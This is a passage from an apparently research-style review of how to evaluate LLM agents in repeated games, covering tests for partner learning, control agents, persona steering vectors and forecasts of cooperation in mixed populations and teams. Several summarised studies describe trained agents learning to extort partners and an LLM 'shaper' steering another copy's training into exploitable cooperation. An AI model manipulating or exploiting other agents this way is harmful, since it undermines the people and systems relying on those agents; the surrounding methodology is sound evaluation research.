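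Telling models who their partner is can also make them play worse. Hayler and colleagues told models in the cat-and-dog game that they were playing an identical instance of themselves. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases without this announcement and in about 5% with it. Instead it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B removed the wall more than 95% of the time without the announcement and around 50% with it. The models behaved as if a copy would naturally share their idea of what the light meant, but their own idea of it was inconsistent. Newer models are not reliably better at the game, since GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 even without the announcement.

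An evaluator should describe the partner in the same neutral words in every pairing, so that the partner's stated identity can't affect the results. A second set of runs can add the true identity. If a model cooperates more with its copy only when told that it is playing a copy, the label is responsible. Kundu and colleagues' games lasted one round. Longer games would also show whether the label's effect fades, as it should if the model is learning about its partner.

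### A pattern that failed against the next opponent

*Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) reports a case in which a model's play against one opponent did not predict its play against the rest. When such predictions work, they save the work of filling in every cell of the table. The study mainly examines GPT-4.1 playing 16 personas, but it includes 50-round games of rock-paper-scissors against programs designed to exploit the model.

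In earlier games, GPT-4.1 had almost always changed its move after losing. Nakajima wrote a program to exploit that habit, but it gained only 0.008 points per round, which could be chance. A program that tracked one-step patterns in GPT-4.1's moves lost 0.118 points per round, while one that tracked longer patterns gained 0.215. GPT-4.1's moves were therefore predictable, but not from the habit seen in earlier games.

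The success of the program that tracked longer patterns suggests that GPT-4.1 may follow a fixed rule covering more than one past round, which is a simpler explanation than adaptation to the new opponent. Under such a rule, its response to a loss would depend on what happened before the loss. Different opponents create different sequences, so the same rule could look like "always switch after losing" against one opponent and like something else against another. Nakajima calls the comparison across opponents descriptive because it was not preregistered.

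An evaluator could test the simpler explanation by fitting a rule that depends only on the last two rounds to GPT-4.1's games against one opponent, then using it to predict GPT-4.1's moves against the others. If the predictions are accurate, the games in one cell of the table are enough to predict the rest of GPT-4.1's row. If they fail even after sequences of moves that were common in the first set of games, either the rule depends on more than two rounds or GPT-4.1's play depends on the opponent itself.

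## Checking the tests on agents whose behaviour is known

To check whether a test works, an evaluator needs control agents, players whose way of choosing moves is known in advance. Running the test on GPT-4.1 can't show this, because nobody knows whether GPT-4.1 follows a two-round rule. The test should label a negative control, which follows a fixed rule, as fixed, and a positive control, which learns about its partner, as a learner.

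Salmon (2001) ran a similar check in economics. In *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, he simulated players with known learning rules and applied four statistical methods to their moves. All four had difficulty telling the rules apart. In *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon concluded that the usual tests have little power to reject a wrong model.

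### Choosing the controls

The five strategies in the first section's table are easy negative controls. Rules with longer memories are harder controls, and there are too many to test them all. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) points out that a rule using only the last round needs four probabilities of cooperating, and one using the last two rounds needs 16. Each further round multiplies the number by four, so a ten-round rule needs more than a million.

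The evaluator therefore has to pick rules that a test might mistake for learning. Two candidates among Affonso's 13 scripts are "soft majority", which cooperates if the partner has cooperated more than half the time, and "gradual", which punishes with longer and longer runs of defection. The Axelrod Python library has over 230 strategies for repeated games.

A particularly hard negative control is learning tit-for-tat, from *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019). This player keeps a probability of cooperating, *p*, and moves it towards the partner's last move after every round:

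after the partner cooperates: *p* becomes (1 − η)*p* + η

after the partner defects: *p* becomes (1 − η)*p*

With η = 1 this is ordinary tit-for-tat. With η = 0.2, each of the partner's moves counts 80% as much as the one after it. The rule never changes, but *p* is a running average of the partner's moves, which is close to an estimate of what the partner is like.

For positive controls, the evaluator can program the Bayesian learners from the first section or use Xie and colleagues' opponents, whose belief updates are known. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complex candidate, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff in full and weights its partner's payoff by the probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. If it can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3, it does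 so whenever that probability is above one third.

Suppose the reciprocator starts with a probability of 50% that its partner is also a reciprocator, 25% that the partner is selfish and 25% that the partner gives to everyone, and allows for errors in 2.5% of moves. If the partner gives nothing at the first opportunity, the probability that it is a reciprocator falls to about 2%, and the reciprocator stops giving. If the partner gives once and then withholds, that probability returns to about 50%, and the reciprocator keeps giving. Tit-for-tat would respond the same way in both cases, because the partner's latest move is the same.

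### What two of the tests do with known agents

The third section described two pairs of written records. In the first pair, the partner defects in round 10, after a good record in one case and a bad record in the other. In the second pair, partners A and B cooperate equally often, but only A copies the model's moves. The table shows how often five agents would cooperate in round 11.

| Agent | Correct label | Good record | Bad record | Partner A | Partner B |
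|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Fixed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-round rule: cooperate if the partner did so in at least half of the last ten rounds | Fixed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Learning tit-for-tat (η = 0.2, *p* starts at 1) | Fixed | 80% | 21% | 59% | 66% |
| Learner that considers tit-for-tat and a coin-flipper | Learner | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Learner that considers a 90% and a 10% cooperator | Learner | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

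The bad record here is three cooperative moves followed by seven defections. The coin-flip learner starts with even odds and assumes a 5% error rate for tit-for-tat. It cooperates if the probability that its partner plays tit-for-tat is above 65%, the threshold from the first section. That probability is 99.8% after partner A's record and 0.5% after partner B's.

Comparing the good and bad records detects both learners but also flags two fixed rules. Comparing A with B flags neither rule, provided the evaluator has said in advance that a learner should cooperate more with A. The direction has to be stated because learning tit-for-tat cooperates slightly more with B. But this comparison misses the last learner, which never considers whether its partner is responding to it.

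That learner's belief depends only on how many times the partner has cooperated and defected, so it makes the same moves as soft majority except in ties. No test based only on moves can label both correctly. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) makes the general point that rules like learning tit-for-tat are ordinary strategies with the history "rolled up" into a richer summary. To tell such a learner from a scripted strategy that makes the same moves, the evaluator has to use the tests that change the game or announce a new partner. If those tests are unavailable, the evaluator can only label both "undecided".

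### Running the check

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends a procedure called model recovery, in which researchers simulate every candidate model, fit every candidate to each simulation and count how often the fit picks the right one. Adapted to tests for partner learning, it has five steps:

1. Write down which results will count as evidence of learning.
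2. Build the control agents, and have them make random errors about as often as the language models do.
3. Put them through the same games as the language models, with the same number of rounds and runs.
4. Use half of the agents to set the thresholds, and count the mistakes on the other half.
5. Freeze the procedure and test the language models.

The error rate in step 2 matters because noise makes differences harder to detect. In the third section's test for partner-specific learning, the difference to detect was 0.22. If an agent counts as a learner when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, 50 runs per cell detect this learner only 46% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 112 runs per cell. If the learner also plays the opposite of its intended move 10% of the time, the difference shrinks to 0.176, and reaching 80% takes about 203 runs per cell.

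Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that the Bayesian Reciprocator often identified a selfish partner within a few interactions, but needed longer games when players made more mistakes. It also took longer to tell a fellow reciprocator from a partner that gives to everyone, since both start by giving. A game that is long enough to detect one kind of learning can therefore be too short to detect another.

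The evaluator should also analyse each language model separately, for the same reason that Qwen3's two personas needed separate analysis in the fifth section. *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (Wilcox, 2006) showed that pooling players who differ can severely bias a comparison between models of learning. The bias favours reinforcement learning, in which players repeat actions that have worked well, over learning based on beliefs about the other player.

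### How often a verdict is right

Suppose a third of the models are learners, and the tests detect 80% of learners but wrongly flag 10% of fixed players as learners. Among 30 models, the tests would then flag 8 of the 10 learners and 2 of the 20 fixed players. A positive result would therefore be right for 8 of the 10 flagged models, and a negative result for 18 of the 20 others.

These figures depend heavily on how common learners are. If 10 in 100 models are learners, the tests flag 8 of them and 9 of the 90 fixed players, so 9 of the 17 positive results are wrong.

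A test can correctly label every player of one kind and still be unreliable when it assigns that label. In one simulation in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, the fitting procedure correctly labelled every player that chose at random, but it also labelled so many other players "random" that the label was right only 54% of the time. It correctly labelled just 30% of the players that followed the most complex model, but when it assigned that model to a player, it was right 97% of the time.

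The 10% false-positive rate also depends on which fixed players the evaluator chose. Suppose the tests flag none of the 30 fixed players with short memories and 4 of the 10 with long ones, which averages to 10%. If every language model that doesn't learn follows a long-memory rule, the relevant rate is 40%. In that case, if a third of the models are learners, a positive result is right only half the time. The evaluator should therefore report the rates for short and long memories separately. These rates are also uncertain when there are few fixed players, since a test that flags none of 30 could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 10%.

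The good-and-bad-record test and the switching test tend to make the same mistakes, because a rule that counts the partner's moves over a long period can fool both. Requiring a positive result from each therefore helps less than it would if they failed independently. With independent failures at these error rates, a model that both tests flagged would be a learner 97% of the time.

### A learner that nobody programmed

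Each agent in Weis and colleagues' experiments was a small recurrent network with a 128-number memory that it updated after each round. Both agents got 1 point if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers trained some agents with a standard reinforcement learning method. Others learned to predict how games unfold, simulated the next 15 rounds and favoured the moves that did well in the simulation.

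They explain how cooperation arose by taking the training apart:

- Agents that met only the random partners learned to find the best reply to each new partner within a game.
- The researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, cooperating just enough to make cooperation the frozen agent's best reply while keeping the larger share of the points.
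- They then paired two extortionate agents. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within the game, and further training reinforced the change.

In the mixed pool, the random partners keep the agents adaptable, which leaves them open to extortion by one another. This mutual extortion then turns into cooperation. The last step was less reliable with the standard method, where some pairs returned to defection depending on the random starting point.

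Both comparison conditions ended in mutual defection. In one, the network received the random partner's five probabilities at the start, or a row of zeros if the partner was another learning agent. In the other, the researchers removed the random partners. For the prediction-based agents, they also replaced the initial training games with random moves, so removing the partners may not be the only cause of those agents' defection.

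The agent from the first step is a good positive control because its ability to adapt came from training, as a language model's would. But its partners' probabilities never changed during a game, so it might fail the switching test even though it is a learner. The agents from the comparison conditions are poor negative controls until they have been tested with varied partners, because an agent that defects may still be able to infer how its partner plays.

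### An opponent that learns between games

Some agents learn only between games. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 20-round games. The copy called the opponent saw only the rules and the previous round, and its weights were updated after every game. The other copy, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes that carried over from game to game. The shaper's weights were updated only after five games, so its training rewarded it for steering how the opponent learned.

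In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points, mutual defection gave each 1, and defecting alone gave the defector 4. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and scored 1.00 point each per round. When one player was a shaper, it scored 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, so by the end the opponent was cooperating with a partner that nearly always defected. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point per round by defecting. An evaluator who expects learners to score more as they learn would not have recognised this opponent as a learner.

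Within any single game, the opponent follows a rule that reacts only to the previous round, so the tests should label it as fixed. This makes it a useful negative control for tests of learning from the history. It also shows that the label applies only to the current weights, which matters if a developer keeps training a model on its interactions with others.

As a control, Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether extra information alone explained the shaper's success. They gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current game. This changed nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, where each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, the better-informed player earned 2.60 points and its opponent 1.38, which looked like shaping. They then changed the letters that stood for the opponent's moves, which altered how often it swerved at the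 start of training. The better-informed player now earned 1.00 and its opponent 3.00, so the apparent advantage had come from the opponent's starting behaviour.

The control's counts restarted with each game, and it trained on the ordinary schedule. Because it differed from the shaper in both ways, the experiment can't show which difference made shaping possible.

### Changing the tendency while the history stays the same

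An evaluator can also make controls from a language model by altering its activations. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had Qwen 2.5 7B answer 50 moral dilemmas with instructions to be altruistic or self-interested, and took the average difference between its activations in the two cases. Adding a multiple of this "persona vector" to the activations made the model more generous with no change to the prompt. When it had $100 to share with a player who had no say, it gave $15 on average without the vector and up to $55 with three times the vector.

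The researchers made another vector for forgiveness and tried it on written histories. In one, the partner had cooperated for three rounds and then defected. Because the history was the same at every strength of the vector, evidence about the partner can't explain any change in the model's choices. The evaluator could use versions of one model that differ only in their tendency to forgive to check that a test for learning gives the same result for each.

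However, steering a model's tendency may also change what it expects of others. Sun and Zhang made separate vectors for how altruistic or forgiving the model expects others to be. These shifted its predictions about others more than the vectors for its own behaviour did, but the two kinds of vectors overlapped. Steering a model to cooperate more might therefore also make it expect more cooperation. Longer games could help to separate the two effects, since evidence about the partner should correct a changed expectation but not a changed tendency, but Sun and Zhang tested only single decisions.

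The evaluator also has to measure what a steered model does, because what it writes can mislead. In a trust game where the partner had previously kept everything, GPT-4.1 mini rated the model's answers as more forgiving when the forgiveness vector was stronger, yet the model sent the partner less money while writing about rebuilding confidence through small, careful steps. Subtracting the altruism vector had weak and erratic effects, and subtracting more than twice the vector made the model more generous in two games. The direction that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found in Llama 3 8B acts directly on cooperation and might give cleaner controls, but it would also need checking on new prompts.

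### From small agents to large models

A test that mislabels soft majority as a learner would make the same mistake with a language model that plays soft majority. Failures on controls are therefore a good guide to how the test will perform on language models, but successes are a weaker one. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* describes successful recovery as a best case, because the process behind real behaviour is probably more complex than any of the simulated models.

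The experiments with trained and steered agents also don't establish whether the results hold for much larger models. Weis and colleagues tested only small networks, though they suggest that their route to cooperation would extend to language models because these already adapt to what is in their prompts. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be harder to shape or better at shaping others.

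Scripts are limited as controls for any test that relies on the prompt, because they can't read it. When the prompt announces a new partner, a script discards the old record only if its programmer programmed it to, so the programmer has decided the result. Scripts also can't misread a table or be influenced by the word "Cooperate". A better negative control would be a language model that is instructed to play soft majority and gets the same prompts as the models under test. The evaluator would first need to check that its moves follow the rule.

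Positive controls also need to vary in their aims. Once the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied had concluded that its partner always cooperates, it became much more likely to defect, as a points-maximiser would. Anthropic's frontier models never defected against such a partner in Affonso's games. If these models are learners, they are more like the Bayesian Reciprocator than like Weis and colleagues' agents, and a test calibrated only on points-maximisers could fail to identify them as learners.

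Programmed learners also make full use of the evidence, but Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama's beliefs moved too little in later rounds. Suppose the coin-flip learner in the table shifts its log-odds by only a fraction of what Bayes' rule requires. If that fraction is below about a tenth, ten rounds with partner A are not enough to raise the learner's probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat above 65%. The learner then defects against both partners, and the test labels it as fixed. An evaluator should include learners with several such fractions and report the smallest fraction at which the tests still detect learning.

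## Predicting how mixed populations of agents will behave

An evaluator who has tested models individually, and checked the tests on agents with known behaviour, can try to forecast how often a mixed population of agents will cooperate. The forecast requires different information depending on whether the models have fixed dispositions or adapt to their partners.

### What each account requires

In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. If those rates were unconditional tendencies, a population in which half the agents played like each model would cooperate 36.5% of the time, no matter who met whom, and an evaluator would only need to know the mix of models to predict that rate.

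If the models follow reaction rules, cooperation also depends on which agents are paired with each other. By the calculation below, the same population would cooperate about 8% of the time if agents met only the other kind, 23% if they met at random and 39% if they met only their own kind.

With partner learning, the outcome also depends on the order of events. Suppose two copies of the learner from the third section's switching test play each other. Each assumes that its partner cooperates either 90% or 10% of the time and never changes, and starts with even odds on the two. If one copy defects by accident in rounds 1 and 2, the pair is stuck in mutual defection from round 4. If the same two accidents happen in rounds 9 and 10, after eight rounds of mutual cooperation, the other copy has seen enough cooperation to keep cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players would get stuck in mutual defection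 in both cases.

A learner that carries its record from one partner to the next may treat a new partner well or badly depending on whom it met before. The evaluator then needs to know each agent's earlier partners. This isn't necessary if every game starts from a fresh prompt.

If behaviour depends on the prompt, the evaluator has to test the agents with the prompts they will have in deployment. The evaluator can't just measure a prompt's effect against scripted partners and add it to the forecast, because in Ye and colleagues' experiments the effect of the same format change could be much larger or smaller when two copies of a model played each other.

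### A forecast from two conditional rates

If a player's next move depends only on its partner's last move, the second section's formula for the overall cooperation rate also works round by round. With *p* now standing for the player's rate after the partner cooperated and *q* for its rate after the partner defected, the formula becomes

*c*(next) = *q* + (*p* − *q*) × the partner's current rate

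For Opus 4.6 in Affonso's games, *p* was 0.928 and *q* was 0.045, and it always cooperated in the first round. GPT-5 Nano's rates were 0.021 and 0.010, which makes it a near-constant defector. Applying the formula to both players round by round gives these forecasts for the Opus-like player:

| Partner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Average over ten rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
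| Its copy | 100% | 93% | 76% | 59% | 76% | 38% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 100% | 7% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 5% |

Two copies drift away from full cooperation because each defects after about 7% of the other's cooperative moves, and cooperation seldom resumes after a defection. Their cooperation rate settles at *q* / (1 − *p* + *q*), or 38%. In an evenly mixed population, the Opus-like player cooperates about 46% of the time on average and the Nano-like player stays near 1%. The population therefore cooperates about 23% of the time, well below the 36.5% that unconditional tendencies would give.

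Small errors in *p* have large effects. If the true value were 0.90, two copies would average 69% over ten rounds and 31% in the long run. At 0.95, they would average 82% and 47%. Forecasting long games therefore requires a more precise estimate of *p* than forecasting short ones.

Another reason to doubt the 76% forecast is that Opus 4.6 never defected against the script that always cooperates. Its 92.8% reciprocation rate must therefore combine perfect reciprocation with some partners and weaker reciprocation with others. Two copies that both open with cooperation might never defect. Affonso played Opus 4.6 only against scripts, so those games can't show whether two copies would keep cooperating.

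Pooled rates have the same problem for other models. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, measured how often GPT-4o mini cooperated after each outcome of a round. In games with a 10% chance of ending after each round, it cooperated 99.2% of the time after mutual cooperation and 33.3% of the time after it had defected against a cooperator. A single rate for cooperation after the partner cooperates combines these two cases. If the second made up a tenth of the total, that rate would be 92.6%, close to Opus 4.6's.

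Suppose also that the partner's defections were split evenly between the two remaining outcomes, after which GPT-4o mini cooperated 15.5% and 8.9% of the time. If two copies open with cooperation, their predicted average cooperation rate over ten rounds is 79% using the two pooled rates and 95% using the four separate rates. The formula above doesn't work with four rates, so the evaluator has to track the probability of each joint outcome from round to round.

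### What the forecast's errors reveal

When real agents play the predicted games, the pattern of errors can show what the forecast left out.

| Error | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Present in round 1 and similar with every partner | The prompt or the model version differs from the one tested |
| Opposite directions for different partners, growing with the evidence about them | Partner learning, or a rule with a longer memory |
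| Only after certain sequences of moves | The rule uses more rounds than the forecast assumed |
| Different for the same partner depending on whom the agent met before | The agent carries something over between partners |
| Both directions, with no pattern | Chance |

When two agents react to each other, even a slightly wrong *p* produces an error that grows over the game. The evaluator can prevent this buildup by forecasting one step at a time, using the partner's actual last move instead of its predicted rate. If the model still cooperates more than predicted with one partner and less with another after the same recent moves, the rule is missing something about the partner or the earlier history.

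In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in the round after being exploited 3.4% of the time in one tournament and 11.0% in another, where they kept reintroducing a player that moved at random. A rule based only on the last round would give the same rate in both. The model may have adapted to stray defections, or it may have a longer memory. The difference could also be due to chance, because they ran each tournament only once.

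The evaluator should leave some whole partners out when estimating the rates and use them only to check the forecast, because a wrong rule can fit the other partners' data perfectly. If the previous section's ten-round rule counts all the rounds so far when fewer than ten have been played, it makes the same moves as tit-for-tat against scripts that always cooperate or always defect. Against a script that alternates, starting with cooperation, tit-for-tat cooperates in six of ten rounds and the ten-round rule in all ten. Holding out random rounds from the first two scripts would never expose the mistake.

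An evaluator who wants to forecast how mixed populations behave should include other models among the held-out partners. The evaluator can estimate each model's rule from its games with scripted partners, predict the result for every pair of models, and then play the games to check. The predictions should at least beat the simplest alternative, that each model cooperates at its own average rate with everyone.

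### Measuring responses in the setting where agents will act

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, successfully made this kind of forecast for a different decision. They placed 1,000 copies of Mistral 7B on simulated social networks. Each copy was told how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it. The researchers had first asked single agents the same question 200 times for each combination of the number of accounts followed and the number sharing, and they used the answers to predict how far each post would spread.

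The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed before it spread to most of the network. They failed when the researchers used only the fraction of contacts who had shared, not the number. An agent shared at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had.

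Baumann and Starnini point out that good predictions were to be expected here, because the agents had no memory and based their decisions only on the information in the prompt. Agents in a repeated game have much more to react to. The failure with fractions is more useful to evaluators, because it shows that a response measured in one group size may not hold in another. Conditional rates from two-player games may therefore be a poor guide to behavior in groups of ten.

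The stated length of the game can matter just as much. When Payne and Alloui-Cros told Gemini 2.5 Flash that the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, it cooperated 99.2% of the time after mutual cooperation. At 75%, Gemini never cooperated after mutual cooperation, while GPT-4o mini always did. A forecast for the shorter games based on both models' rates in the longer ones would have been badly wrong for Gemini.

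### From games to teamwork on science tasks

Most forecasts so far have used behavior in one game to predict behavior in another. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, asked whether models' behavior in games predicts how well they work together on other tasks. They tested 41 open models from twelve families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six games. Ten copies of a model usually played in two groups of five, with 50 simulations per model.

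The same models then analysed artificial datasets about ecology, faulty sensors, medical biomarkers and the location of resources. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence on data, modelling, evaluation and writing, and paid for their tokens from one shared budget of $0.50 to $10. GPT-5.4 mini scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions.

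The table shows how much each score changed for each one-standard-deviation increase in the behaviour in the first column, holding the other predictors fixed. The 95% interval excludes zero for every number except +0.043.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort, when the lowest effort among all players limits everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
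| Collective risk: contributions to avoid a possible loss of everyone's savings | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring: units taken from a shared pool for work that one weak member can ruin | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common pool: units taken from a pool that regrows | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Common pool with sanctions: the same, but players can pay to punish group members | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
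| Public goods: tokens given to one's own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Kumar and colleagues controlled for the task, budget, team size, model size, whether the model reasons before answering, and its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The associations with the O-Ring game are the most consistent. Models that took more from the shared pool did worse on all three scores, and taking more is about four times as strongly linked to completeness as instruction-following is.

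These results don't show that cooperative models generally make better teams. Giving more in the public goods game is associated with less accurate and less complete reports, and higher effort in the weakest-link game is associated with lower quality. The O-Ring measure is also hard to interpret as selfishness. If all ten players take the same amount, they succeed only if each takes at least 6 of a possible 10 units, so a player who takes very little makes it harder for the group to succeed.

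The two largest coefficients, +0.651 and −0.520, are the least reliable when read separately. They measure how quality is associated with behavior in two common-pool games that differ only in whether players can punish. A model one standard deviation above average in both games would gain only 0.131. Large coefficients with opposite signs often appear when two predictors are closely related and it is hard to separate their effects in a regression.

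Kumar and colleagues also repeated the analysis in two stages, so that the science results could not influence the estimates of game behaviour. All 18 associations kept their direction, but three changed in whether their interval excluded zero. The O-Ring results barely changed, but the whole regression explained 41% of the variation in quality, down from 53%. The shares for accuracy and completeness were about 30% and 25%.

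A bigger concern is the small number of models. The six game measures and five ability measures vary only between models, so the regression uses eleven predictors to explain differences among 41 models. It has no separate term for each model and treats the thousands of conditions as independent evidence about the games, so its intervals are probably too narrow. Predicting the scores of model families left out of the fit would be a better test. Every simulation also used copies of one model, so the study doesn't show whether a model's behavior in the games predicts how it works with other models.

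If the associations also hold for new models, the games could save a lot of testing. All six games together took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science run, and about 20 simulations were enough for a stable estimate of a model's play.

### Unwilling or unable?

A team of agents may perform poorly because they won't help each other or because they can't do the work. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to separate the two in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model each held pieces of information that the others needed for their tasks. The researchers prompted them to maximise the group's total revenue. In one condition, software made all the requests and the models only had to answer them. In another, software answered the requests and the models only had to ask for information and submit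 finished tasks.

The table gives the share of the best possible result in each condition for three of the eight models.

| Model | Models do everything | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

Teams of o3 agents fail because the agents don't supply what others need, while teams of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents fail because the agents don't ask or submit well. In a mixed team, the Gemini agents should supply the o3 agents with what they need and get little back, so the o3 agents would complete most of the tasks. You couldn't predict this from either model's score with its own copies. Yadav and colleagues tested only teams of identical models, so the prediction is untested.

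They interpret the low scores when software makes the requests as a failure to cooperate, but o3-mini's results don't fit that interpretation easily. When the models handled every step themselves, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests and reached half of the best possible score. Its score fell to 17% only when software sent requests to every available holder in every round. Receiving so many requests may have confused the model or changed how it behaved.

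Yadav and colleagues found no link between a model's general ability and its team's performance. But their correlation of 0.16, across eight models, is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. This result therefore doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues, who found that larger models played closer to what was best for the group, while mathematical ability made no detectable difference.

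### The right average from the wrong individuals

A forecast can get a population's cooperation rate roughly right even if it mispredicts what individual agents do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (June 2026) compared language models with people who had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a large network. They tried nine open models on a grid of 625 players and chose a Llama 4 model for the rest of the study because its cooperation came closest to the human data.

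Like people's cooperation, the model's fell early and then levelled off, and it was similar on the grid and on a network where some players had many more neighbours. Some of this agreement comes from how the researchers chose the model. People also cooperated somewhat more than the model, 36.8% of the time on the grid compared with 29.1%.

Individually, the copies resembled people much less. On the grid, cooperation rates varied more among people (standard deviation 17 points) than among the model's copies (7 points). After a copy had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again typically differed by about 40 points from that of a person with the same share of cooperating neighbours. After a defection, having more cooperating neighbours shifted the copies' chance of cooperating in the opposite direction from people's. Replacing a fifth of the copies with random players reduced the 40-point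 gap to 26 points.

These differences would matter as soon as the partners changed, just as they mattered for the three players in the first section who all averaged 55%. Kumar and colleagues' team scores are also group results, so the same caution applies to them.

### When successful agents spread

The mix of models in a population can change because users copy what seems to work for others. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. GPT-4o turned the descriptions into programs, which played 1,000-round games in populations of 12. After every player had met every other, the researchers copied one player, chosen with a probability proportional to its points, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. They repeated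 this process until only one attitude remained.

If attitude made no difference to points, aggressive players would take over in 33% of populations when they started as 4 of the 12 players, and in 67% when they started as 8. The table shows how often they actually took over, with 100 populations per cell. In the runs with noise, 10% of moves were the opposite of what the player intended.

| Model and prompt | From 4 of 12 | From 4, with noise | From 8 of 12 | From 8, with noise |
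|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, asked to criticise and improve its strategy | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked to criticise and improve its strategy | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |

Selection usually worked against aggression, but less so when players made mistakes. The starting mix also mattered. With GPT-4o and the standard prompt, when 4 of the 12 players are aggressive, an aggressive player earns 22.8 points per round over its 11 games and a cooperative one earns 27.2. With 8 aggressive players, both earn 21.4, which explains why the aggressive players then took over about as often as chance would predict. With 10, an aggressive player earns 20.6 and a cooperative one 18.5. Populations that start slightly above and slightly below 8 aggressive players can therefore end up with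 opposite attitudes.

In September 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros had language models compete against ten well-known strategies. Each of the five phases had 24 players. The first phase had two of each kind, and kinds that scored above average got more copies in the next phase.

| Chance that a game ends after each round | GPT-4o mini: cooperation | Copies in phase 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperation | Copies in phase 5 |
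|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 3 | 85.2% | 2 |
| 25% | 87.1% | 2 | 76.8% | 2 |
| 75% | 95.7% | 0 | 2.2% | 16 |

In the shortest games, Gemini defected almost every time and eliminated every other kind of player except a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection. In the longest games, the most successful player was a program that used Bayes' rule to infer which of four strategies its partner was following. It grew from two copies to seven, so learning about partners can help when games last long enough for a player to use what it learns.

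At 25%, the population did not change at all. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium "sweet spot", but the real reason may be rounding. Under their rule, a kind of agent with two copies keeps two unless its score is at least 12% above average or more than 13% below it. Smaller differences had no effect, though they could add up over many generations in a larger population.

The largest study is *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026). For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. Welfare was scored from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best. After 2,000 generations, the results depended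 heavily on how many agents played together.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective attitude, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Collective attitude, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that some small groups happen to consist entirely of collective agents and do so well that others copy them. In the public goods game, the incentive to contribute is also weaker in larger groups. Contributions are doubled and shared equally among all players, so a player who gives 1 point gets 0.50 back in a group of 4 but 0.03 in a group of 64.

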